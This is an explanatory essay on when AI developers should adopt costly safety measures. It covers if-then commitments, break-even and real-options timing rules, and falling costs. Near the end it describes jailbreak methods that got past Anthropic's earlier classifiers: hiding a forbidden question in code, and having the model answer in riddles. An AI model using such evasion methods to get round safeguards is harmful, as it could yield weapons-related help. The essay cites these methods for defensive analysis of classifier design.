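# Setting triggers in advance for costly AI safety measures

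## What is a trigger for a safety measure, and when is a measure not yet worth its cost?

In AI safety policy, a trigger is a condition that an organisation writes down in advance and that obliges it to adopt a named safety measure once the condition is met. Most organisations that write triggers are frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Their safety measures range from filtering users' requests, to guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), to halting development altogether. Some of these measures cost more than they are worth today but will become worthwhile as models grow more dangerous or the measures grow cheaper. With a trigger, an organisation tries to settle when it will adopt a measure before the cost is due and gives it a reason to delay. Setting the condition well requires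 some idea of when a measure becomes worth its cost.

### The break-even test

A developer may spend money on equipment and engineering to set up a safety measure, then more every year to keep it running. The measure may also delay the release of its models or make them less useful to customers. Delay and lost usefulness are easy to leave out of a budget and can be much larger than the spending. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, reports that someone at an AI company with about 30 staff worried that the company might have to stop its research and put the whole team on security to reach the level under discussion. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* expresses the burden of a measure as lost speed, for example as equivalent to a 20% slowdown of all the developer's staff and computing power.

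Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the burden of safety work by the services customers lose. A laboratory's chips can serve customers, build stronger models or support safety research, so extra safety work takes chips from one of the other two uses. In Gan's baseline scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months before AI outperforms top human experts, about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe then falls from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Gan takes the budget as fixed and asks how to spend it most safely, without putting a money value on a catastrophe. Deciding whether the budget itself is worth spending would require such a value.

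That price is the measure's benefit, which is the amount by which it reduces expected harm. Expected harm is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do, added up across the outcomes. A hypothetical developer could build an isolated facility for its model weights. The facility would cost $100 million, paid once on the day it opens, with no running costs and no effect on the company's products. The developer faces one serious attempt a year to steal its weights. It estimates that one attempt in a hundred would succeed and that a theft would do $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The facility would reduce that to zero.

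Harm prevented later counts for less than harm prevented now. At a discount rate of 10%, the first year's $10 million is worth $9.09 million today, the second year's $8.26 million, and so on down. The endless series adds up to $10 million divided by 0.10, which is $100 million, so the measure exactly breaks even. With the other costs put back in, the break-even test is to adopt a measure once

b / r > K + D + (c + u) / r

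where b is the yearly fall in expected harm, r the discount rate, K the one-off spending, D the one-off cost of delay, c the yearly running cost and u the yearly value of lost usefulness. The formula treats the yearly figures as constant for ever, which they never are, and the answer is touchy. At a 5% discount rate the same protection is worth $200 million, and at 20% only $50 million. If the facility became obsolete after ten years it would be worth about $61 million. A running cost of $2 million a year would lift the break-even point from $10 million of prevented harm a year to $12 million. And passing the test does not by itself mean buying today, because keeping the choice open can have a value of its own.

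People disagree most about whose harm belongs in b. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the damage from a theft, the facility is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the company that has to pay for it. The gap is much wider for the largest risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and finds that, even on the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, this planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid extinction. No company counting only its own losses would arrive at a similar figure. However, the figure assumes the risk is removed completely, which no known measure does, so it is better read as a ceiling on spending than as a budget.

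Partly for this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would ideally leave it to regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also describe a rule from other industries that weights the test towards safety by requiring operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean three times the benefit, the developer in the example would have to build once expected harm passed about $3.3 million a year.

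The break-even test is a standard for judging decisions, but it doesn't describe well how companies make them. Redwood Research points out that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will tend to pick the measures that satisfy those people, which may not be the ones that remove the most risk for the money.

### The parts of a trigger

A break-even figure in a spreadsheet binds nobody. To make a trigger of it, the organisation has to choose an indicator, which is an observable quantity such as a test score, an incident count or a price, and a threshold, the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. It has to name the measure precisely enough that someone could order it. It needs an honest figure for the lead time, the time between the decision to adopt the measure and the day it works. Some person has to be responsible for reading the indicator and starting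 the work. Finally, there has to be a consequence if the work does not happen. For the isolated facility, a complete trigger might read:

> If the security team confirms a second serious attempt to steal model weights within any twelve-month period, the company will order the isolated facility within 30 days and open it within a year of the order. The chief security officer is responsible and reports every attempt to the board. If the facility opens late, the company will not start a larger training run until the facility is working.

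The threshold is two attempts a year because the facility only breaks even at one. At two, the expected harm is $20 million a year and the facility is worth $200 million. The number of attempts stands in for expected harm, which nobody can observe, and using it this way depends on the assumed 1% success rate and $1 billion of damage. A more capable model would be worth more to a thief and do more damage if stolen, so the same threshold would then be too high.

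The measure a trigger sets off need not be the expensive one. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests that when an early test reaches a level of concern, the right response will often be to pause and build better tests, since the risk may turn out to be absent. It also notes that a company allowed to rewrite its tests after reaching a threshold has ample opportunity to write ones it will pass.

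The consequence also needs care, because a company can easily ignore a mild one and has a motive to misread its own indicator when the consequence is severe. The developer Anthropic gave this motive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached its higher thresholds, because they led to very costly measures or even a pause.

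### From responsible scaling to if-then commitments

The idea entered AI policy in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". METR, then called ARC Evals, used that name and had been advising several parties on such policies before Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a promise to pause training or delay release whenever safety procedures fell behind. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general case. Such a policy states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous until the protections improve.

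METR wanted a policy to have five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These match the parts above fairly well, except that lead time is not a separate component. METR asks that responses happen in time to contain the risk, but a developer could cover all five components without stating how long its protections take to build.

The phrase "if-then commitments" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted governments to adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to state which safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their systems.

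Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, worked through one such commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his example, the risk is that an AI model could do the job of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so spread a skill that few people have. The "if" is a tripwire capability, which the model reaches when it can advise a malicious person well enough that an attempt to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon would have a substantial chance of success. In his notes, Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10%.

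The "then" addresses two ways to get around a model's refusals. Users can trick a model into answering with prompts known as jailbreaks, so the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so the developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

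Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because that would require novices to build and release a real weapon. Karnofsky's primer suggests substitutes, ranging from laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials to simple question sets. The question sets are cheap to run but much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, while doing well is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the "then" part of the commitment can apply once tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The company's own assurances are not enough either, and Karnofsky expects the scheme to depend in the long run on qualified outside auditors and on regulation.

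The commitment appealed to people largely because they could support it without first agreeing on when, or whether, AI would become dangerous. Those who expected dangerous models within a year could support it because it would soon bring real protections, while those who thought the danger was decades away or imaginary could support it because they did not expect its condition to be met soon, if ever. Painter, METR's policy director, argues that such sceptics have no grounds for complaint, since if they are right the policy requires no intervention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that until the conditions are met, the developer pays for designing and running the tests but need not slow development.

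The sceptic does pay something in advance, though far less than the price of the full measure, because a measure with a long lead time needs staff and money well before the condition is met. Painter counts it as an advantage that these policies already lead companies to hire more people for security and safety. The compromise also depends on tests that both camps trust, as METR said from the start. Even so, the compromise spread quickly. METR (2025) examined nine further company policies for the elements it had found in earlier ones, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of developers' safety frameworks.

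### Danger triggers and worth triggers

A danger trigger fires when a model can do some specified thing, such as coach a novice through building a weapon. A worth trigger fires when the benefit of a measure exceeds its cost. Karnofsky's primer links the two by openly assuming that some version of the weapons commitment has benefits greater than its costs. The trigger for the isolated facility is a worth trigger, since its threshold comes from the break-even calculation.

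One approach is to set triggers only for dangers so large that the measures must be worth their cost. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that a tripwire should involve a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of one causing more than $100 billion. In principle, the measures should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying AI's benefits. Cheap measures need no tripwire, because a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible.

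With stakes that high, the $100 million facility is easy to justify. It breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Measures that delay a company's whole business are much harder to justify this way. A $20 billion measure would have to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by two percentage points, and keep it that much lower every year. So the difference between whether a danger exists and whether a measure is worth its cost matters most for the measures that developers will least want to take.

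The two triggers can fire at different dates because expected harm depends on more than capability. Koessler and colleagues list other factors, including how many malicious people have access to the model and how well society has prepared, and they warn that thresholds which ignore likelihood can be too strict. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, estimates the harm from a model with some ability to carry out cyber intrusions. With public access, the added expected harm could exceed common benchmarks for catastrophic risk (the paper uses $1 billion a year as a rough reference). With internal use only, it stays much closer to the acceptable range. These estimates are a first calibration, but they illustrate how a danger trigger could fire on the day the model passes a test, months before release makes a costly safeguard worthwhile.

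A measure can also be worth its cost before any test shows a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues note that tests can sometimes demonstrate such a capability but cannot reliably rule one out. Suppose a model has passed no alarming test, but the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that it has an undetected ability that would cause an expected $1 billion of harm a year. Given that 2% chance, the expected harm is $20 million a year, and a $100 million measure that prevented it would already be worth twice its cost. A fall in price can also make a measure worth its cost, even if no model's capabilities change. If the isolated facility cost $40 million, it would break even at $4 million of prevented harm a year.

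Measures prompted by the same capability need not all start at the same time. In his primer, Karnofsky allows that a risk might justify tighter security around a company's private models but not a ban on publishing model weights, because a ban would sacrifice the large benefits of openly available models.

A developer can therefore miss its own deadline or adopt a measure later than the date it became worth its cost, and the two delays need to be measured separately. If a danger trigger fires in March and the promised facility opens on schedule the following March, the company has kept its commitment, but it may still have opened the facility two years after it became worth the cost. Another company may miss its own deadline by six months and lose nothing, because its threshold was so cautious that the measure was not yet worth buying.

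## Should an organisation wait even after a measure breaks even?

The isolated facility costs $100 million and breaks even once it prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. A company that builds it as soon as it breaks even gets its money's worth, but loses the chance to find out first whether it needed the facility. Economists call the value of that chance option value, or the value of waiting. They study it in real options theory, which treats a possible investment like a financial option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. When that option is valuable, the best time to adopt a measure is after the break-even date, and a company that waits until then has not acted too late.

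### Waiting for a year

Suppose the company expects $12 million of harm this year. If nothing changes, the facility is worth $120 million, so building it today gains $20 million. Suppose also that by next year the company will know more about the people trying to rob it. Either they are skilled, and the expected harm will be $18 million a year from then on, or they are clumsy, and it will be $6 million. The company thinks the two are equally likely.

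If the thieves turn out to be skilled, the facility will be worth $180 million next year, and building it then will gain the company $80 million. If they are clumsy, it will be worth $60 million and the company won't build it. Waiting therefore offers a 50% chance of gaining $80 million in a year, which is worth $36.4 million today at a 10% discount rate. That is $16.4 million more than the company would gain by building now, even though building now comfortably passes the break-even test.

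The $16.4 million is the net of three amounts. Going without protection for a year costs the company $10.9 million in today's money. Keeping the $100 million for another year saves it $9.1 million, and avoiding a 50% chance of paying $100 million for $60 million of protection is worth another $18.2 million.

The case of skilled thieves does not enter that sum, because the company then ends up with a facility whether or not it waits. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, calls this a "good news principle", under which the value of waiting comes from the regret avoided if the danger turns out to be small. He admits that this may seem counterintuitive, since one would expect the worst case to matter most when deciding whether to delay action. The worst case drops out of the sum only because the company can still build next year.

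The standard version of this example is the factory in Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A firm can gain $300 by investing now or an expected $386 by waiting a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. If today were its only chance, it should invest today. It should also invest today if the factory cost less than $642 instead of $800, because the income lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of knowing more. Similarly, if next year's news will still raise or lower the expected harm by half, the company should build the facility immediately once this year's figure is above $17.1 million.

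### The McDonald-Siegel rule

A real company can wait two years, or ten, and its news arrives bit by bit. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to stop waiting if there is no deadline. Applied to a safety measure, their rule uses these quantities:

- V is the present value of the harm that the measure would prevent if the company adopted it today.
- F is the full cost of the measure, which the company pays once and cannot get back.
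- a is the average growth rate of V per year.
- s² is the variance of the yearly percentage change in V, so s is roughly the size of a typical year's swing.
- r is the discount rate.

The company should adopt the measure the first time that V/F reaches β/(β − 1), where β is the root above 1 of

½s²β(β − 1) + aβ = r

(McDonald and Siegel use another letter; β here keeps it apart from the b of the break-even test.)

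The reasoning takes two steps. Suppose the company resolves to adopt the measure when V first climbs to some level V\*. On that day it will gain V\* − F, but the day may be far off, so the gain has to be discounted. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar received on that day is worth (V/V\*) to the power β now. The further V still has to climb, the less the dollar is worth, and the equation above fixes how quickly its worth shrinks. The plan as a whole is therefore worth

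(V\* − F) × (V/V\*)^β

A higher V\* makes the gain larger but delays it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, V\* = F × β/(β − 1).

If r = 10%, s² = 0.10 and there is no growth, the equation for the facility becomes 0.05 × β(β − 1) = 0.10, so β(β − 1) = 2 and β = 2. The ratio β/(β − 1) is then also 2, so the company should wait until the facility would prevent harm worth $200 million, or $20 million a year. The trigger in the previous section fired at this level. The threshold is twice the break-even level whenever the variance equals the discount rate and V has no trend, and McDonald and Siegel offer this doubling as a rule of thumb.

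A variance of 0.10 means that the company's estimate typically moves by about 32% in a year. McDonald and Siegel put the stock market's yearly swing at 20%, and with swings of that size the facility's threshold would be $156 million. Larger swings raise the threshold because the company gains from a big rise in V, which makes the facility more valuable, but loses nothing extra from a big fall, since it would not build in that case.

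| Assumptions (r = 10%, F = $100 million) | β | Adopt when V reaches | Harm in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² = 0.04, no growth | 2.79 | $156 million | $15.6 million |
| s² = 0.10, no growth | 2 | $200 million | $20 million |
| s² = 0.20, no growth | 1.62 | $262 million | $26.2 million |
| s² = 0.10, harm grows 5% a year | 1.41 | $341 million | $17.1 million |
| s² = 0.10, no growth, 20% yearly chance that V drops to zero | 3 | $150 million | $45 million |

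If the expected harm rises by 5% a year, its present value is this year's harm divided by 0.05, so the facility breaks even at $5 million of harm a year. But paying $100 million to stop $5 million of harm this year makes little sense when waiting a year saves about $10 million in interest. The company should wait until the expected harm reaches $17.1 million a year, more than three times the break-even level. This is still below the $20 million at which it should act against a threat with no trend.

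The last row adds a hazard rate, which is the yearly chance that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here it is the chance that the facility becomes pointless, perhaps because the company stops training models worth stealing. McDonald and Siegel show that such a hazard adds to the discount rate. With a 20% hazard, the right-hand side of the equation becomes 0.30, β rises to 3, and the threshold falls to $150 million. The threshold falls because the option to build is worth less to hold when it may vanish before the company uses it.

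The lower threshold does not by itself mean that the company should build sooner, because the same hazard also lowers V, as McDonald (1998) notes in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*. If the harm may end at any moment, preventing $10 million of it a year has a present value of only $33 million, so the facility must prevent $45 million a year to be worth $150 million. The lower threshold leads to earlier adoption only when the hazard could end the chance to adopt but would not affect a measure already in place.

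### Sunk costs against lasting damage

So far, we have assumed that each year of waiting exposes the company only to that year's risk, and that the harm does not carry over into the next year, as when a company replaces a stolen computer. But much damage lasts longer. For example, a company cannot recall a stolen copy of its model weights.

Environmental economists have worked on this problem the longest. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes one kind of irreversibility that favours waiting and another that favours acting early. A power company that fits scrubbers to clean its smoke cannot recover the money if the smoke proves harmless, and this sunk cost is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere long after emissions stop, and some damage to ecosystems is permanent. Acting now therefore brings a "sunk benefit" that later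 action cannot recover, which is a reason to adopt a policy even before it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The argument for early action is the older of the two. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year studied projects that destroy something irreplaceable. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is irreversible, or wait until the next period, when the benefits of developing and preserving it will be known. A planner who waits can then choose the better use, which on average is at least as good as choosing now from expected benefits. Fisher shows that the formula for this advantage is identical to the one for the advantage of delaying an investment. The same mathematics can therefore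 support delaying a dam or delaying a safety measure, depending on which step is irreversible.

Which effect is larger depends on the numbers, as a two-period example in Pindyck's 2001 paper shows. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will turn out to be $10 or $30. Waiting is better by $87 million if the pollution decays by 2% a year, but acting now is better by $162 million if it decays by 1%. Part of this change is unrelated to option value, because longer-lasting pollution does more damage, which raises the policy's ordinary benefit from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Greater uncertainty can make waiting better even at 1% decay, as it does when the two possible damage figures are $0 and $40.

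In the models in Pindyck's 1998 paper, which let the policy start at any time, more uncertainty always means more delay. In one of them, a policy passes the cost-benefit test when damage reaches $16 a ton, but society should wait to adopt it until damage reaches $32, the same doubling as in the facility example. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He also assumes that every dollar of the policy's cost is sunk, which he concedes may be extreme. The economist Sims reports that the effect of sunk costs is often larger than the effect of the added pollution. But uncertainty does not always favour delay. According to Pindyck, Charles Kolstad found that faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if pollution is permanent and the policy has no sunk cost, and that uncertainty can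 favour either acting or waiting once part of the cost is sunk.

The case for early action is stronger when delay makes the future more uncertain as well as worse. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reworked one of Pindyck's models so that pollution fluctuates more as it accumulates. With enough uncertainty, the best policy is then to cut emissions immediately. Saphores also found that Pindyck had overstated the case for delay by letting the amount of pollution fall below zero. Ruling that out lowered the threshold for action in one highly uncertain case from 25.75 million tons to 18.5 million. AI may be closer to Saphores's version of the model, since a company probably widens the range of possible outcomes as it releases more capable models to more users.

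The risk of sudden disasters is also a reason to adopt a measure earlier. In *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry*, Dikos and Sgouridis studied the 1990 American law, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, that required new oil tankers to have double hulls. When they modelled pollution as building up smoothly, they found that the rule was worth adopting only once its benefits reached at least 2.6 times its cost. When they modelled oil as arriving in large random spills, the ratio fell to about 2.2. A lower ratio makes sense, because a spill can do years' worth of damage in a day while everyone is still waiting for information. The figures themselves are unreliable, because they build on formulas from Pindyck's papers of 2000 and 2002. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, report that some of the solutions in those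 papers were wrong. Dikos and Sgouridis also assume that double hulls prevent every spill, so adding spills to the model increases the benefit of double hulls as well as the urgency of adopting them.

### When waiting is worth nothing

*Real Options and Environmental Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Zhao, lists four conditions for waiting to have value: the payoff must be uncertain, delay must be possible, the delay must teach the investor something, and the investment must be costly to reverse. If any one is missing, the ordinary break-even test is enough. AI safety measures often fail to meet one of the last two conditions.

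McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting has no value if a company can always recover the cost of a measure. Suppose the company could sell the isolated facility next year for the full $100 million. Building now would then be worth $38.2 million, compared with $36.4 million for waiting, because the company could get its money back if the thieves proved clumsy. A partial refund helps little. A resale price below $60 million changes nothing, because the company would rather keep the facility, and building now becomes the better choice only if the price is above about $96 million. McDonald likewise finds that being able to scrap a project barely moves the threshold unless the scrap value is close to the original cost.

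This divides the costs in the break-even test into two groups. Construction costs and the cost of a delayed launch are mostly sunk. Running costs and lost usefulness mostly stop when the measure stops. A filter on users' requests that a developer can switch off tomorrow needs no premium for waiting, and the developer should run it from the first day that it prevents more harm than it costs. The premium belongs only to measures such as the facility, where most of the money goes in at the start. (Some measures are easy to switch off technically but awkward to withdraw in public, and a company that would never dare to remove a safeguard should treat its running costs as sunk too.)

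Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker is assumed to learn about the returns by waiting. If the company in the first example learned nothing by waiting, it would gain the same $20 million a year later, which is worth $1.8 million less than gaining it today.

A developer may learn very little just by waiting. With one attempt a year and $1 billion at stake, as before, the skilled thieves of the first example would succeed 1.8% of the time and the clumsy ones 0.6%. A year without a theft would lower the probability that the thieves are skilled only from 50% to 49.7%, and the expected harm from $12 million to $11.96 million. A successful theft would raise the expected harm to $15 million. The facility passes the break-even test in either case, so waiting a year to see whether a theft succeeds has no value because the result cannot change the decision.

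The company would have to get better information, for example by paying experts to try to break in. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to wait. The variance in McDonald and Siegel's rule measures how far the estimate will move as new information arrives, and a company can be very uncertain yet expect no new information. If it sets a threshold above break-even, it should be able to name the test or investigation it is waiting for.

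### How exact does the threshold have to be?

A written trigger has to be simple enough for staff to apply and for outsiders to check, so it shouldn't require solving a quadratic equation for each new security report. A rough threshold does nearly as well as the exact one. At break-even, a plan to build the facility when V reaches $200 million is worth $25 million, while plans to build at $150 million or $300 million are each worth $22.2 million. Any threshold between $150 million and $300 million therefore keeps at least 89% of the value of waiting, but one close to break-even loses most of it.

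McDonald tested this more widely. He considered two rules that managers might plausibly use: investing when a project's expected return reaches 20% a year, or when its value reaches 1.5 times its cost. He compared them with the exact rule for projects with different growth rates, discount rates and volatility. The simple rules generally kept at least half of the option value and often as much as 90%. For one typical project, the exact threshold was 1.63 times the cost, and any threshold from 1.35 to 2.12 times kept 90%. The rules did worst on projects with low volatility, where there is little reason to wait and a fixed hurdle causes too much delay. When projects had a yearly chance of becoming worthless, the 1.5 rule kept only 20% in the worst case, where the chance to wait was worth little anyway.

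So a company can fix a round multiple, such as twice the break-even level, and keep it as its estimates of growth and variance change. Even if the 20% hazard applied and the exact threshold were $150 million, a trigger set at $200 million would keep 84% of the value of waiting. The company should focus on estimating V, where a mistake costs much more.

McDonald also found that investing too late usually costs less than investing too early. That finding may not apply to safety measures, because an investor who waits too long loses some income but can still invest afterwards, while a safety measure adopted too late may not prevent the harm.

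### Where the theory fits AI risk badly

McDonald and Siegel assume that the investor knows V today and is unsure only about its future. For public projects they let V be the analysts' best guess. Garcia criticises Pindyck's model for a similar assumption, that the decision-maker observes the state of the environment perfectly at every moment. AI developers have nothing close to this knowledge. Gan's two scenarios from the previous section start from a 25% and a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that threefold gap is wider than the premium for waiting in most rows of the table above. When estimates of V differ by a factor of ten, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 1.5 or 2 times the cost.

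If the expected harm grows faster than the discount rate for ever, its present value is infinite and the rule has no solution. The harm can grow that fast for a few years, but the company then has to model each of those years separately.

The theory also assumes that whoever waits bears the cost of waiting. A developer that postpones the facility keeps the interest on $100 million and the benefit of learning more, while outsiders bear most of the risk in the meantime. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the damage, a company that applies the rule to its own share of V will build when that share reaches $200 million. By then the facility is worth $2 billion to society, ten times the level at which society would want it built. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows the reverse for natural resources, where private developers invest more than is socially optimal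 when they control the decision. Competition gives developers another private reason to delay or hurry, depending on what rivals do.

The hardest problem is a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Bad news doesn't affect the value of waiting because the company can respond to it next year, but after a large enough catastrophe it can't. The calculation can allow for this if the company counts the whole loss in the year it happens. Suppose the facility would prevent a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. It is then worth $1 billion, or ten times its cost, and the rule would favour waiting only if the company expected its estimate to swing by about 127% in a typical year. But if the company counts only the losses it would survive to pay, V will be far too low, and the rule will recommend a delay that no one bearing the full loss would choose.

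Safety regulation in other industries tends to favour acting before a measure breaks even. Under the "grossly disproportionate" standard, the company might have to build the facility at $3.3 million of harm a year, whereas under the McDonald-Siegel rule it would wait for $20 million. The higher figure is reasonable when the measure has a large sunk cost, the company itself would pay for the harm and survive it, and the company is running a test that could change its decision. For a danger that falls mainly on outsiders or allows no second attempt, there is no good case for setting the trigger above break-even.

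## How does a falling cost change the date of adoption?

In the example so far, the isolated facility costs $100 million whenever the company builds it. But new technology usually gets cheaper, and a company that expects a lower price has a reason to wait even if it knows exactly how much harm is coming. This effect is separate from the premium for uncertainty and can easily be larger.

### Interest plus the price cut

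Suppose the price of the facility falls at 40% a year, from $100 million today to $67 million in a year's time. (Rates in this section compound continuously, so a 40% rate lowers the price by only a third over a year.) The expected harm stays at $10 million a year, so building the facility today would just break even. If the company waits a year, it suffers harm worth about $9.5 million in today's money, but it pays $67 million for the facility, worth $60.7 million today, instead of $100 million. The saving of $39.3 million is larger than the harm, so building today would be a mistake.

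The general rule comes from making the same comparison over a very short delay. Keep b, r and K from the break-even test, and let g be the rate at which the one-off price K falls. A buyer who waits saves interest at a rate of rK a year and gets a price cut at a rate of gK a year, but goes without protection worth b a year. The buyer should therefore adopt the measure once

b = (r + g)K

Calculus gives the same answer. If the company builds at date T, when the price is K(T), the plan is worth e^(−rT) × (b/r − K(T)) today, and setting its derivative to zero gives b = (r + g)K(T). If the price is not falling, g is zero and the rule becomes the break-even test. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) derives a discrete-time version, in which a firm adopts a new technology once the gain from having it for one more period exceeds what the firm would save on the fixed cost by waiting.

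With r at 10% and g at 40%, the yearly harm has to reach half the price. At today's price that means $50 million a year, five times the break-even level. If the harm stays at $10 million, the company has to wait until the price has dropped to $20 million, which takes 4.0 years. The facility will then be worth $80 million more than it costs, a gain worth $53.5 million today. All of that gain comes from waiting, because building today would gain nothing.

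| Rate at which the price falls | Price at the best date | Best date | Value of waiting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $50 million | 6.9 years | $25.0 million |
| 20% a year | $33.3 million | 5.5 years | $38.5 million |
| 40% a year | $20 million | 4.0 years | $53.5 million |
| 80% a year | $11.1 million | 2.7 years | $67.5 million |

A faster fall makes the wait more valuable but also shorter, because the price gets to the right level sooner.

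The wait is much shorter if the danger is growing. If the yearly harm starts at $10 million and grows at 60% a year, perhaps because each new model is more valuable to thieves, the best date is only 1.6 years away. The facility then costs $52.5 million and prevents $26.3 million of harm a year. Building then is best even though the company pays more than twice what it would have paid after four years. Growth after that date makes the facility more valuable but doesn't change when to build it, because the rule compares only the current year's harm with the current year's savings. For the same reason, the rule still works when harm grows faster than the discount rate, where the McDonald-Siegel rule has no solution.

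Mistakes in timing also cost more when the harm grows fast. If the company builds two years after the best date, it loses $3.7 million in today's money when the harm is constant, but $48.6 million when the harm grows at 60%. So a falling price can justify some delay even against a fast-growing risk, but the company needs to be precise about how long to wait.

The price is easy to observe. The company could get a quote every six months and commit to building once its estimate of the yearly harm reaches half the latest quote. The trigger's weak point is g, because it is a forecast. A company that doesn't want to spend the money can always predict a large price cut next year, so the trigger should specify the expected source of the cut and lower the threshold if the cut doesn't arrive. Suppose the price gets stuck at $60 million. While it was still falling 40% a year, the facility had to prevent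 $30 million of harm a year to be worth buying. Once the price stops falling, $6 million a year is enough, and the company should build immediately.

Balcer and Lippman's *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984) found the same effect in a model where a firm revises its expectations of progress as time passes since the last innovation. The firm buys the best available technology once its own has fallen far enough behind. If no further advance comes, it may buy a technology that it was right to turn down earlier.

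### Running costs, and what happened to classifiers

None of this applies to a cost that the company pays year by year. Suppose a filter on users' requests prevents $10 million of harm a year and costs $9 million to run this year and $6 million next year. If the company switches it on today, it gains $1 million this year and still pays only $6 million next year. Waiting for the lower price would gain it nothing. If the filter cost $15 million a year and got cheaper at 40%, the company should wait about a year, until the cost had fallen to $10 million, and then start. For a measure with both kinds of cost, the rule becomes

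b = c + u + (r + g)K

where c and u, the running cost and lost usefulness from the break-even test, take their current yearly values. A long contract, or a stock of chips bought for the purpose, moves money from c to K and brings back the reason to wait.

Classifiers are the clearest real case. These are small AI models that check users' requests and another model's answers for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse another 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

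A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they had improved on this. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through computer code, or to have the model answer in riddles that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the answer. The first remedy was to replace the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. This increased the computation required by about half.

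The cost then fell in two steps. First, a cheaper classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the more accurate one. Together with newer underlying models and better engineering, this reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. The second step used linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. Running a probe therefore adds almost nothing to the cost.

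| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 1) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 1 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | about 1.5 | 9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | about 0.28 | 9 |
| Two stages with linear probes | about 0.04 | lowest of the four |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The bounties and questions changed between rounds of testing, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Experts outside the bounty programme did break the two-stage system without probes, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

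The paper's main figure, a fortyfold reduction in compute, is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 27-fold. If that generation had the same overhead as the original system of January 2025, the overhead has fallen from 23.7% to roughly 0.9%. Unnecessary refusals seem to have fallen too. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, although this figure counts all flags, whereas the earlier 0.38% was an increase in refusals.

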